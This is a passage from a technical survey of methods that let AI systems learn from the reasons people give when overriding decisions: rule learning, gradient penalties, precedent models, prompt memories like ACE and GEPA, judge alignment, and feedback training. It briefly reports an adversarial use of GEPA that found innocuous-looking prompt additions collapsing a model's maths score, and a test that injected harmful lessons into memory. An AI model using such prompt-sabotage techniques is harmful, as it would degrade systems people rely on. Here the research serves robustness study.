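An anonymous reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the work, had a different worry, that the method seems to leave the user with all the work of building the model. The objection is fair, since the program never discovers a condition that nobody has named. It matters less for overrides than for most machine learning, because the person overriding the system has already looked at the case and often knows why she is rejecting the system's output.

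### Rules that must include the expert's reason

A company with thousands of past decisions might prefer a program to find the rules, with people supplying reasons for only a few cases. Možina, Žabkar and Bratko (2007) developed such a program, ABCN2, in *Argument based machine learning*. It extends CN2, an older program that looks for rules that fit a set of labelled examples. An expert can attach a reason to an example, and any rule ABCN2 uses to explain that example must contain the reason.

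In the earlier problem, every customer with an open complaint was also on the old price plan, so CN2 could explain the rejections with either feature. If the reviewer gives "open complaint" as the reason for rejecting account C, ABCN2 must learn a rule that covers account C and mentions the complaint. The rule "no email if there is an open complaint" does this and also fits all the other rejections, so ABCN2 doesn't need a rule about price plans.

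The program may add conditions to the reason, so the reviewer doesn't have to state a complete rule. For example, it might learn "open complaint and more than 50 users" if the company has often sent discounts to smaller customers with complaints. Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, notes that experts can't provide all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some results first. He proposes that the expert and the program take turns, with the expert arguing about particular cases and the program learning again.

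The evidence is encouraging but limited. Možina's doctoral dissertation reports that ABCN2 beat CN2 in every experiment, but there were too few experiments for a valid statistical test because each took up experts' time. He also found that false reasons did not make the learned rules worse, and concluded that ABCN2 can't do worse than CN2. That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence, but some protection against false reasons is plausible because ABCN2 still has the other examples to learn from. A ripple-down system, in contrast, applies a mistaken reason immediately.

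### Penalties on irrelevant features

The methods described so far produce rules, but many AI systems are neural networks, which have no rules for an expert to edit. For these, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the model during training when its output depends on something an expert has marked as irrelevant.

They measure dependence with the input gradient, which is how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. A simple loss of this kind, the quantity that training minimises, is

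$$L = -\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n) + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2$$

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $p(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer $y_n$ for case $n$ with inputs $x_n$. In the second part, $s_n$ is the model's score for the case and $x_{nd}$ is its feature $d$. The mark $A_{nd}$ is 1 if an expert called that feature irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the marks count.

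Complaints and the old price plan again serve as the example. Suppose the model adds up the weights of the features an account has, and the weights for these two must total −4 to best fit the rejections. Without the second part of the loss, any split of that total fits equally well. The reviewer then marks the price plan as irrelevant for account C. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalties are as follows.

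| Weight on complaint | Weight on old plan | Penalty | Effect on an old-plan customer with no complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | None |
| −2 | −2 | 4 | Score falls by 2 |
| 0 | −4 | 16 | Score falls by 4 |

Training now favours the first row, which is the reviewer's actual rule. But she has only said what to ignore. If the same customers had all joined before 2020, the model could put the whole −4 on the joining date without penalty, and she would have to notice this and mark that feature too. Giving "open complaint" as a positive reason would have ruled out both substitutes.

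In this example, one mark affects every account because the weight on the old plan is the same for all of them. In a neural network, the gradient can differ from case to case, so the price plan might have no effect on the prediction for account C but still affect predictions for other accounts. The expert may therefore have to mark many cases.

Ross and colleagues report that, on several datasets, the method produced models that generalised much better when conditions differed between training and testing. They also describe a version that needs no marks and produces several models that separate the cases in different ways. If one model relied on complaints and another on price plans, the reviewer could choose between them.

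Later researchers applied the idea in interactive settings. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) cites work by Teso and Kersting, in which users correct a program's explanations of its answers, and by Schramowski and colleagues, who used interactive explanations to improve how deep neural networks learn. A user who corrects an explanation can at least see which substitute the model has moved to.

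If a feature never matters, deleting it is simpler, as Tien and colleagues did with the joint speeds of their reaching robot. The penalty is more useful when a feature matters only in some cases. The old price plan may be irrelevant to a discount for account C but important when the company decides whom to offer an upgrade.

### Decisions as precedents

Account C's reason is that settling the complaint takes priority over winning back logins. Courts also have to decide which considerations outweigh others. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, use a theory of precedent called the reason model, in which each decision and its reason set a priority between considerations. Later decisions must be consistent with the priorities already set.

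Suppose four considerations apply to account C. Two favour the email: logins have fallen, and the customer is large. Two count against it: the customer has an open complaint and received a discount last month. The reviewer rejects the email and gives the complaint as her reason. Canavotto defines the resulting priority like this:

$$U <_c V \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U \subseteq X \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{prem}(r) \subseteq V$$

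Here $c$ is the decided case, $X$ is the set of considerations present in it, and $\mathrm{prem}(r)$ is the reason given for the decision. $U$ is any set of considerations for the losing side, and $V$ is any set for the winning side. The formula gives $V$ priority over $U$ if everything in $U$ was present in the case and $V$ includes the stated reason. For account C, an open complaint therefore outweighs the fall in logins and the customer's size, even when both are present.

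Account H is a small customer with a fall in logins, an open complaint and no recent discount. The precedent rules out sending the email, because the reviewer has already decided that an open complaint outweighs a fall in logins.

Account J has a fall in logins, an open complaint and a contract that ends in ten days. Nobody weighed an expiring contract in account C's case, so the reviewer can decide either way. If she sends the email because of the contract, she sets a second priority, that an expiring contract outweighs a complaint. The first priority still applies, and account H still gets no email.

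If the reviewer had rejected the email to account C without explanation, the company could safely conclude only that the complaint and the recent discount together outweighed the reasons for sending it. That would not settle whether to email account H, which has had no recent discount. By naming only the complaint, she set a broader precedent.

Canavotto and Horty's version also allows intermediate considerations between the basic facts and the final issue. For example, an open complaint and an unanswered refund request might both mean that the company owes the customer a reply. If the reviewer gave that as her reason, her decision would also guide later cases about refunds. A slightly more general reason like this can cover more cases without the company needing a new rule for each. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who works on AI and law, has argued that intermediate considerations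 play no role in how precedents constrain later decisions, but Canavotto and Horty disagree.

Precedents can come from people with different levels of authority. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025), which builds on this work, shows how a classifier could account for a decision's date and a court's rank. A company could likewise let a manager's decision override a reviewer's. *Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024) takes a step towards adapting the model for AI systems that have to acquire norms. Its long-term goal is transparent and verifiable representations. This line of work is still mostly a theory of how to keep decisions consistent. It doesn't guarantee that the first decision was right, and a bad precedent would bind later reviewers as firmly as a good one.

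### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what people can inspect, how much upkeep they need, and what happens when a reason matches no feature on record.

| Method | What people can inspect | Upkeep | A reason that fits no feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | The data and the rule that uses them | Someone enters new facts and corrects old ones | Adds the feature |
| Ripple-down rules | The rules behind a decision and their stored cases | A minute or two per exception | Someone must define the feature first |
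| Discriminative feature feedback | A list of rules with examples | One new condition per corrected mistake | Someone must define the feature first |
| Argument-based learning | Learned rules that contain the experts' reasons | Experts argue about hard cases and the program learns again | Someone must define the feature first |
| Penalties on features | The experts' marks, but no readable rule | Experts mark more cases and engineers retrain the model | A mark can't express it |
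| Precedents | Past decisions, reasons and priorities | Someone settles conflicts and retires outdated decisions | A person can name it, but someone must recognise it in later cases |

For the software company, ripple-down rules around the existing system look like the best place to start. They have by far the longest record of everyday use, and the reviewer can add an exception while she still remembers the case. Argument-based learning makes more sense if the company has many old decisions but few reasons. If it already uses a neural network and doesn't want to put rules around it, penalties may be the only one of these methods that fits.

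A large set of rules can be hard to understand even when each rule is readable. A pathologist can follow the handful of conditions behind one comment, but nobody is likely to read all 16,000 rules. In the purer versions of ripple-down rules, nobody ever deletes a rule, so an outdated one stays in place with an exception added to it. Richards describes a partial remedy: counting how often each rule fires and how often experts accept the result. If reviewers reject half of rule 2's decisions, the rule needs attention.

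Most of the methods fail when a reason refers to a feature the system doesn't have. They can use "office closed" only if some field, calendar or calculation shows whether the office is closed. Some missing features are easy to supply because the data already contain them in another form. Pacific Knowledge Systems gives pathologists a language for defining new features from the laboratory data and using them in rules. The software company could similarly define a feature for "logins fall every July" from past logins.

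The holiday is different because it can't be calculated from the login data. Other reasons are even harder to turn into an input. If the reviewer rejects an email because the customer "sounded fed up on the phone", the company could add a box for the customer's mood, but account managers would have to fill it in after every call and agree on what counts as fed up. It may be better to keep the reviewer's sentence as text and let a language model read it the next time the account comes up.

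## Keeping reasons in prompts and memory

If the company's system runs on a language model, it can use a written reason, such as "the customer sounded fed up on the phone", without a new rule or retraining. The software stores the reason as a short lesson and adds it to the prompt when a similar case comes up. The model's weights stay the same, so the lesson affects a decision only if it is in the prompt.

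### From one summer to the next

In July 2026 the reviewer rejects the email to account B and types "it's a school, they're always quiet in summer". A year later, logins fall at account K, a school that joined in the autumn. The reviewer's comment has to pass through four steps to prevent a pointless email to account K.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A language model turns her comment into a lesson: "If a school's logins fall in July or August, don't propose a discount email" | It writes "Don't offer schools discounts" or "Account B is quiet in summer" |
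| Storage | The software saves the lesson with its scope, its author and the case it came from | It leaves out the scope, so the lesson turns up in decisions about contract renewals |
| Retrieval | The software finds the lesson when account K's logins fall | It finds lessons about other sharp falls instead |
| Use | The model reads the lesson with account K's details and proposes no email | It proposes the email anyway, or misses a sign that this school really is leaving |

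Retrieval usually works by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then scores each stored case or lesson against the new case:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two lists, treated as arrows in space, and the formula gives the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The software takes the few texts with the highest scores and may ignore any that score below a threshold.

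This can work even if account K's record calls it "Northfield College" and never uses the word "school". But the score depends on the whole text, so if most of account K's description is about a fall from 80 logins to nine, the closest match may be a law firm with a similar fall. Searching only on the type of customer and the month would probably work better here.

Small failure rates at each step add up. If rewriting works 95% of the time, retrieval 90% and use 95%, and the failures are independent, her comment has about an 81% chance of producing the right decision for account K. A ripple-down exception would apply every time, as long as someone had recorded account K as a school.

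The company should therefore log which lessons were in the prompt for each decision. If the reviewer rejects the email to account K, an engineer can check whether the prompt included the lesson about schools. If it didn't, the search needs work; otherwise, the lesson probably needs rewording.

### Early systems

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a memory of users' corrections. When someone asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 gave "wood", which sounds similar. The system therefore displayed its interpretation of each question, and the user could reply that "similar to" meant "with a similar meaning". It stored the question with the correction and added the correction to similar later questions.

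GPT-3 interpreted 98% of questions about words correctly, up from 37%. On a harder task, judging whether everyday behaviour is acceptable, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 45.2%. The retrieval method accounted for much of that gain, since an ordinary similarity search reached only 38.5%. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you're studying when you're at a party both involve lying to authority, but the descriptions share almost no words. The researchers therefore trained a second model to guess what correction a new case might need, then searched the memory for that guess. For account K, the equivalent would be to guess "school holidays" and search for lessons about them.

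No users took part in these tests. The corrections came from labels already in the datasets.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tried to do without stated reasons. In their framework, PRELUDE, a person edits a model's draft, and the system infers the preference behind the edit. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works like this:

1. Find the past documents most similar to the new one, and combine the preferences stored with them.
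2. Write a draft that follows the combined preference.
3. Compare the draft with the person's edited version.
4. If the edits are small, store the preference again with the new document. Otherwise, ask a language model what preference would explain the edits, and store its answer.

GPT-4 played the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles. The table shows the total editing over 200 documents, in tokens (words or pieces of words), for the best version of CIPHER on each task.

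| What the system knew | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Preferences inferred from edits | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference for each document | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if people stated their reasons perfectly. Inference achieved 78% of the possible saving on emails but only 37% on summaries. The benefit of asking would be smaller than this gap, because some of the gap comes from retrieving the wrong documents and real people rarely describe their preferences so completely. In a small check, three people edited summaries to match given preferences. Drafts based on inferred preferences needed about twice as much editing as those based on the true ones.

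The scope of the inferred preferences also mattered. Two simpler methods inferred a single preference for all documents, and on summaries both led to more editing than not learning any preferences.

Inference takes none of the user's time, which makes it attractive for matters of style. It works less well for the company's decisions, because a smaller discount can have several explanations and a rejected email leaves no edited draft to learn from.

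### Rewriting the whole prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that revises a system's standing instructions instead of retrieving a lesson for each case. The method needs past cases that a program can score, which it splits into a feedback set and a validation set.

1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the original.
2. Run the system with that prompt on a few cases from the feedback set. An evaluator returns a score for each, with text about what went wrong, such as a compiler's error message.
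3. Show a language model the prompt, the system's working, the scores and the text, and ask it to write a better prompt.
4. Run the same few cases with the new prompt. If the scores improve, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In step 1, GEPA considers every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation case, unless another prompt does at least as well on every case and better on some. It favours prompts that lead on more cases. A prompt that handles schools unusually well can therefore remain a basis for later revisions even if its average score is poor. On four tasks, this approach raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the current best prompt raised it by 6.1.

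Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, including mathematics, answering questions from several documents, and following instructions. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 after 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, at 38% to GEPA's 32%. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2.

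Automatic evaluators supplied the feedback behind these results. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA could also use people's written explanations of their ratings, which the company has, but the benchmark scores don't show how well that works. Revising prompts also isn't always enough. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used a stronger model in place of the expert and found that revising prompts recovered none of the gain from training on the expert's scores in one setting and 25% in another.

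For account B, the reviewer's comment could serve as the evaluator's text, and the language model might add an instruction about school holidays to the prompt. The validation set determines whether GEPA keeps that instruction. If only one of the set's 50 cases involves a school in summer, getting it right adds just two points to the average, and a prompt without the instruction could easily score higher overall. GEPA therefore seems best for reasons that come up often. It is unsuitable for a temporary fact such as account A's holiday.

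### A growing list of lessons

Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, keeps its lessons as separate entries and puts them in the prompt as a "playbook". Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, give each entry an identifier and two counters, which record how often it helped and how often it misled. Account B's reason might look like this after its first few uses:

```
[school-07]  helpful: 3  harmful: 1
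If a school's logins fall in July or August, don't propose a discount email.
```

The same language model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which playbook entries were useful or misleading. The Reflector reviews the attempt and its outcome and extracts lessons. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new or revised entries. Ordinary code then merges them into the playbook, and another step removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. If the system wrongly withheld an email from account G, the school that had exported its records, the Curator could add that exception without touching the other entries.

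Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, and on financial documents. In FiNER, one of the financial tests, the model has to label items in company filings with one of 139 types.

| Method, learning from a separate set of training tasks | AppWorld average | FiNER accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4% | 70.7% |
| GEPA, with correct answers | 46.4% | 73.5% |
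| ACE, with correct answers | 59.4% | 78.3% |
| ACE, without correct answers | 57.2% | 71.1% |

No human comments went into these playbooks. On AppWorld, ACE did nearly as well without the correct answers because failed code gives a clear signal that something went wrong. A wrong label in a filing produces no error message, and almost all of the improvement on filings disappeared without the correct answers. When ACE had to learn during the FiNER test, again without correct answers, its accuracy fell to 67.3%, below that of the model with no playbook.

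The company's problem is more like FiNER. A pointless email to a school doesn't crash anything, so a system that learns only from its own attempts would get little evidence of the mistake. The reviewer's override shows that something was wrong, and her comment would explain what, so the Reflector wouldn't have to infer it. That is a good argument for combining ACE with people's reasons, though these experiments didn't test it.

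### Teaching automated judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade another model's work, because people can't read every output. The company might use one to check draft emails before they reach the reviewer. A judge can disagree with experts even when both use the same written criteria. Databricks, for example, found its judges too "polite" when they graded machine-learning notebooks written by its coding assistant.

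MemAlign, a method in the open-source toolkit MLflow, uses experts' written comments to correct judges. It draws general guidelines from the comments, such as "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language", and keeps them in one memory. A second memory holds individual cases, particularly those the judge got wrong. Account B's comment could therefore produce a guideline about schools, with the original case kept as an example. Experts can give a verdict alone, but MLflow's documentation calls a written rationale "highly recommended". MLflow's *Judge Alignment* also lists GEPA as a method for correcting judges.

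Databricks reported large improvements from its own tool. According to PulseAugur's *Databricks uses MemAlign to improve AI-generated ML code evaluation*, about 50 labelled examples cut the judges' error by 74% to 89% on the criteria where they had been furthest from the experts. On the worst of these, the judge had been off by an average of 0.68 on a three-point scale.

Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), researchers in Shanghai, report a better-documented test in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. They used judges to decide whether chatbots' answers complied with Chinese content rules. Legal experts reviewed a sample of cases where the judges disagreed and wrote corrections. A language model turned the corrections into three kinds of memory: general criteria, specific cases, and cases near a boundary or where criteria conflict.

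The researchers then compared the judges with the majority view of three legal experts on 249 other questions. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Judge | Violations caught, out of 22 | False alarms, out of 227 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no comments | 13 | 5 | 94.4% |
| One judge, with 50 comments | 18 | 7 | 95.6% |
| Majority of three judges, with comments | 21 | 2 | 98.8% |

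Accuracy hardly changes between the first two rows because violations are so rare that a judge that approved everything would score 91%. The number of violations caught is a more useful measure. Adding 50 comments helped a single judge catch five more, though it also raised two more false alarms. The size of that benefit is quite uncertain because there were only 22 violations. The third row doesn't isolate the effect of the comments, because three judges weren't tested without them. The standard itself is also open to dispute, since the experts' agreement score was 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

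Cui and colleagues didn't compare comments with verdicts alone, so part of the benefit may have come from the 50 correct answers themselves. A model can also write the explanations itself. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds similar memories from a language model's critiques of labelled examples. This saves the experts' time, but the model can only guess why an expert chose a label.

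### When lessons pile up

A company with 30 lessons can put all of them in every prompt, which removes the risk of failing to retrieve the right one. At 40 tokens each, they take up 1,200 tokens, about two pages of text. Including 3,000 lessons would take 120,000 tokens, and someone would have to decide which lessons to leave out.

Asking a language model to condense the list is risky. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, rewrote its whole memory after each AppWorld task. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens, and the system's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without any memory. A rewrite like that could keep the general lesson about schools but lose an exception such as account G's. ACE avoids this by adding and editing separate entries. On the standard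 AppWorld tasks, it improved the average by 17.0 points with separate edits and by 3.6 when the model rewrote everything.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much detail a prompt needs. Agrawal and colleagues found that the better methods of revising prompts tended to produce shorter ones, while Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed playbooks. The tasks differ, and Zhang and colleagues accept that a few general instructions are enough for some of them. The company's lessons are mostly exceptions, which lose their value when shortened to a general principle, so the company should probably err on the side of detail.

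Long prompts also cost more. On AppWorld, ACE's playbook raised the input for each task from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. But providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which cut the input bill by 83% in a test with GPT-5.1. Retrieving different lessons for each case would lose part of that discount, because less of the prompt would repeat.

Retrieving too much can be as harmful as retrieving too little. *MemoryBench* (2025) compared systems with and without a memory of feedback. Memory helped overall, but some systems did worse with it, apparently because irrelevant memories ended up in the prompt. In an extreme case, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. Adding facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. Irrelevant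 lessons retrieved by accident should do far less damage, since nobody has selected them to make the model fail.

Some lessons will contradict each other. Suppose a sales manager decides to offer every school a discount in August, before the new term. When account K's logins fall that month, the prompt contains both her instruction and the reviewer's lesson, and the model could follow either. Madaan and colleagues avoided this problem by working with one user at a time, but they expected incompatible entries once several people shared a memory. The software can check for conflicts whenever it saves a lesson and flag them for someone to settle. It needs each entry's author and scope to do this, because the newer lesson shouldn't always take precedence.

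Bad lessons seem to hurt average performance less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to give harmful advice at regular intervals while ACE learned the FiNER task. Accuracy was 76.1% with harmful advice at every fifth step, compared with 78.3% with none. It fell below the original 70.7% only when the advice was harmful at every step. But an average can hide a serious local error. If the system learns from one mistaken lesson to ignore schools all year round, it may handle other customers as well as before but miss every school that tries to leave.

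Lessons also go out of date, and deleting one from the list may not remove every trace of it, for example if a summary elsewhere repeats it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, a benchmark that tests whether a system's answers reflect current information and, separately, whether they leave out information that someone has deleted or replaced. The company could run the same two checks after changing a lesson. If account K moves to year-round teaching, a drop in logins over the summer should lead to an email, and the system's explanation shouldn't mention the school holidays.

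The counters in ACE could help keep the list short. If the lesson about schools has been right 40 times and the company records which customers are schools, an engineer can turn the lesson into a coded exception and delete it from the prompt. That leaves more room for reasons that only a language model can apply, such as that a customer sounded fed up.

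## Training a model on reasons

A lesson in a prompt works only when the software retrieves it. Developers can instead train the model on people's reasons, which changes the weights, so that the system leaves account K alone in July even if the software hasn't retrieved the lesson about schools. But training needs far more reasons than a prompt does, people can't read the weights as they could a lesson, and there is no entry to delete when a reason stops being true. The company would never want to train its system on account A's two-week holiday. Training is better for reasons that stay true and come up often, such as what makes a draft email too chirpy.

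### Training on rewritten drafts

An early method uses each comment to produce a better output, then trains the model to imitate that output. For example, the reviewer might reject the draft to account D and write "too chirpy, and drop the joke about Mondays".

1. A language model reads the draft and her comment and writes several new versions.
2. Software picks the version that best deals with the comment.
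3. Developers train the model to write that version from account D's details alone, without the comment.

They leave the comment out in step 3 because the model should learn to write calmer drafts before anyone complains.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, using only 100 comments, which they wrote themselves. Judges preferred the trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time. The figure was 35% for InstructGPT, which had written the first drafts, and 44% for a model trained on those drafts without revision.

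*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with less impressive results. Hired annotators commented on the most important fault in each of 5,000 summaries. They also wrote their own summaries, which served as the standard.

| Source of the summaries | How often judges preferred them to the annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
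| The model that wrote the first drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the rewrites | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on the rewrites, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 attempts | 50.8% |

These figures are lower partly because the standard was higher. Judges preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' 72% of the time. But that can't be the whole explanation, because with 100 comments the trained model now did worse than the model that had written the first drafts, whereas in 2022 it had done better. The researchers suspect the comments made the difference. Their own comments had often described what a better summary should include, while the annotators' were more varied. A company's reviewers would probably write comments more like the annotators'.

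Much of the improvement in the rewrites didn't depend on the comments. When the model tried to improve a draft without a comment, judges preferred the result to the original 59% of the time. With the comment, the figure was 64%, and choosing the best of five rewrites raised it to 69%. Today's models follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

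The reward model in the last row learned from ordinary comparisons between summaries. It beat every version of training on rewrites alone when used with the model that wrote the first drafts, but it needed 64 attempts for each summary. Combining the reward model with training on rewrites worked better still, which suggests that comments and comparisons carried different information.

Training on rewrites suits drafts better than decisions. For account C, the rewrite of "send the discount email" is "send nothing". The software then discards the comment about the open complaint, and the model trains on account C's details and the answer "send nothing". That is no more informative than the rejection was, because the model could again link the answer to the old price plan rather than to the complaint.

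### Learning which outputs earn which comments

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the comment in the training data. They put the comment in front of the task and train the model to produce the output that received it. For example, the model would learn from the draft to account D what sort of email people call too chirpy. When the model is in use, someone puts a favourable comment, such as "clear, and the right tone", in front of the task, and the model writes something likely to receive that comment.

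They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. In theory, it chooses outputs with these probabilities:

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $o$ is an output and $c$ is a comment. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of producing the output, and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the probability that the output would receive that comment. The symbol $\propto$ means the results still need to be scaled to add up to one.

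Suppose the original model proposes an email to account B 80% of the time and nothing 20% of the time. The reviewer would attach the comment "right for a school in summer" to 2% of the emails and 60% of the decisions to send nothing. Multiplying gives 0.016 for the email and 0.12 for nothing. After these are scaled to sum to 1, the model sends nothing 88% of the time when asked for a decision that would get that comment.

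Ordinary training on tasks, outputs and comments moves the model towards these probabilities without anyone having to estimate them. In a second stage, the model repeatedly produces outputs meant to receive favourable comments, and it is trained on the comments those outputs actually receive.

Luo and colleagues tested this on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the comments and also gave the scores for the GRPO runs.

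| Training | Average on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Fixed set of answers, correct ones only | 30.4% |
| Fixed set of answers, with comments | 28.8% |
| New answers, with scores (GRPO) | 38.4% |
| New answers, with comments | 38.7% |

Comments worked about as well as scores. The model had also learned to connect comments with outputs. On one benchmark, it got 68.5% of problems right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when the prompt contained a comment calling the answer incoherent and incomplete.

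Casual comments also worked. When GPT-5-nano imitated the remarks of ordinary users, the average was 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for professional-sounding reviews in the same setup. This is encouraging for overrides, because a busy reviewer is more likely to type "no idea what this is trying to say" than a careful critique.

When a model generated answers meant to draw praise for being concise, it wrote shorter ones. Those answers received the praise and became training data, and the model then wrote even shorter answers. Luo and colleagues had to filter out comments about length to prevent this.

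Mathematics is a hard test for the method because a score loses little information when an answer is simply right or wrong. The results therefore don't show how much comments would help with a decision like account C's. The method also used scores more than the paper's title suggests. The researchers used scores to select the favourable comments, and chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem for the first stage.

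A company would have two further difficulties. In the main experiment, each round of the second stage used 8,192 new comments, which is feasible only if a language model writes them. The second difficulty is that an override log contains comments only on rejected outputs. The model needs some praise in its training data to learn what earns praise, so the reviewer would also have to comment on some of the emails she accepts.

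### Splitting a score by its reason

A reward model can also learn from reasons. Hwang and colleagues designed their method, ReCouPLe, to prevent causal confusion, such as when a reward model learns to favour red boxes instead of large ones because every large box in the data was red.

ReCouPLe represents everything as arrows in the same space. A neural network turns each recorded robot movement into an arrow $\phi$. A language model that the training leaves unchanged turns the task ("pick up the larger cube") into an arrow $\theta$ and the reason ("the cube is larger") into an arrow $\psi$. The movement's score is $\phi \cdot \theta$. ReCouPLe then splits the movement's arrow in two:

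$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The part $\phi_\parallel$ points along the reason, and $\phi_\perp$ is the remainder, at right angles to it. Multiplying each part by $\theta$ splits the score into $r_\parallel$, which the reason accounts for, and $r_\perp$, which it doesn't. If someone preferred movement $A$ to movement $B$, the penalty for that pair is

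$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\parallel(A) - r_\parallel(B)\big) + \lambda_1 \big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{ratio}}$$

The first term applies the usual penalty for comparisons only to the part of the score that the reason accounts for, so that part has to predict the choice by itself. The second penalises any difference between the two remainders, so they can't explain the choice. The third applies when the reason's part exceeds a set share of the whole score, and it stops the remainder from disappearing. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms.

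The invented figures below compare two reward models on a pair in which the person preferred a large red cube to a small blue one. A "lead" is the large cube's score minus the small cube's.

| | Model that relies on colour | Model that relies on size |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in the reason's part | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Lead in the remainder | 1.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary penalty, on the total lead | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ReCouPLe's first term | 0.55 | 0.15 |
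| ReCouPLe's second term, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ | 2.56 | 0 |
| Total lead when the colours are swapped | −1.3 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training would slightly favour the model that relies on colour, and that model prefers the small cube once the colours change. ReCouPLe strongly favours the other model.

The example assumes that size lies along the reason's arrow, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The network that produces $\phi$ learns from the comparisons, and if every large cube were red, it could put colour along that arrow instead. The experiment made this substitution harder by changing the larger cube's colour between tasks. The cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin. Both tasks came with the same reason, "the cube is larger", and size was the feature that fitted that reason in both. A model trained on both tasks without reasons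 could still learn "red for picking, blue for placing".

Hwang and colleagues trained the reward models on 1,000 comparisons per task in a simulator, then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the movement with the larger cube.

| Tasks in training | Task tested | One task, no reasons | All tasks, no reasons | All tasks, with reasons (ReCouPLe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
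| Two | Pick | 54.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Two | Place | 83.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Four | Pick | 54.0% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Four | Push | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Four | Place | 83.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Four | Pull | 86.7% | 90.7% | 86.0% |

With two tasks, accuracy on picking rose from 54% to 82%. The fairer baseline is 60%, because ReCouPLe also benefited from the second task. With four tasks, its advantage on picking shrank to under seven percentage points, and it did worse on pulling than the model without reasons. A simpler method, which used the reasons as an extra training signal without splitting the score, did best on pulling, at 91.3%.

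The second term in the formula seems essential. Without it, average accuracy in the two-task test fell from 87% to 73%. A looser version of ReCouPLe, which only requires the reason's part to have a larger lead than the remainder, scored 63% on picking. Hwang and colleagues recommend the looser version when people give many different reasons and the movements differ in other ways that matter.

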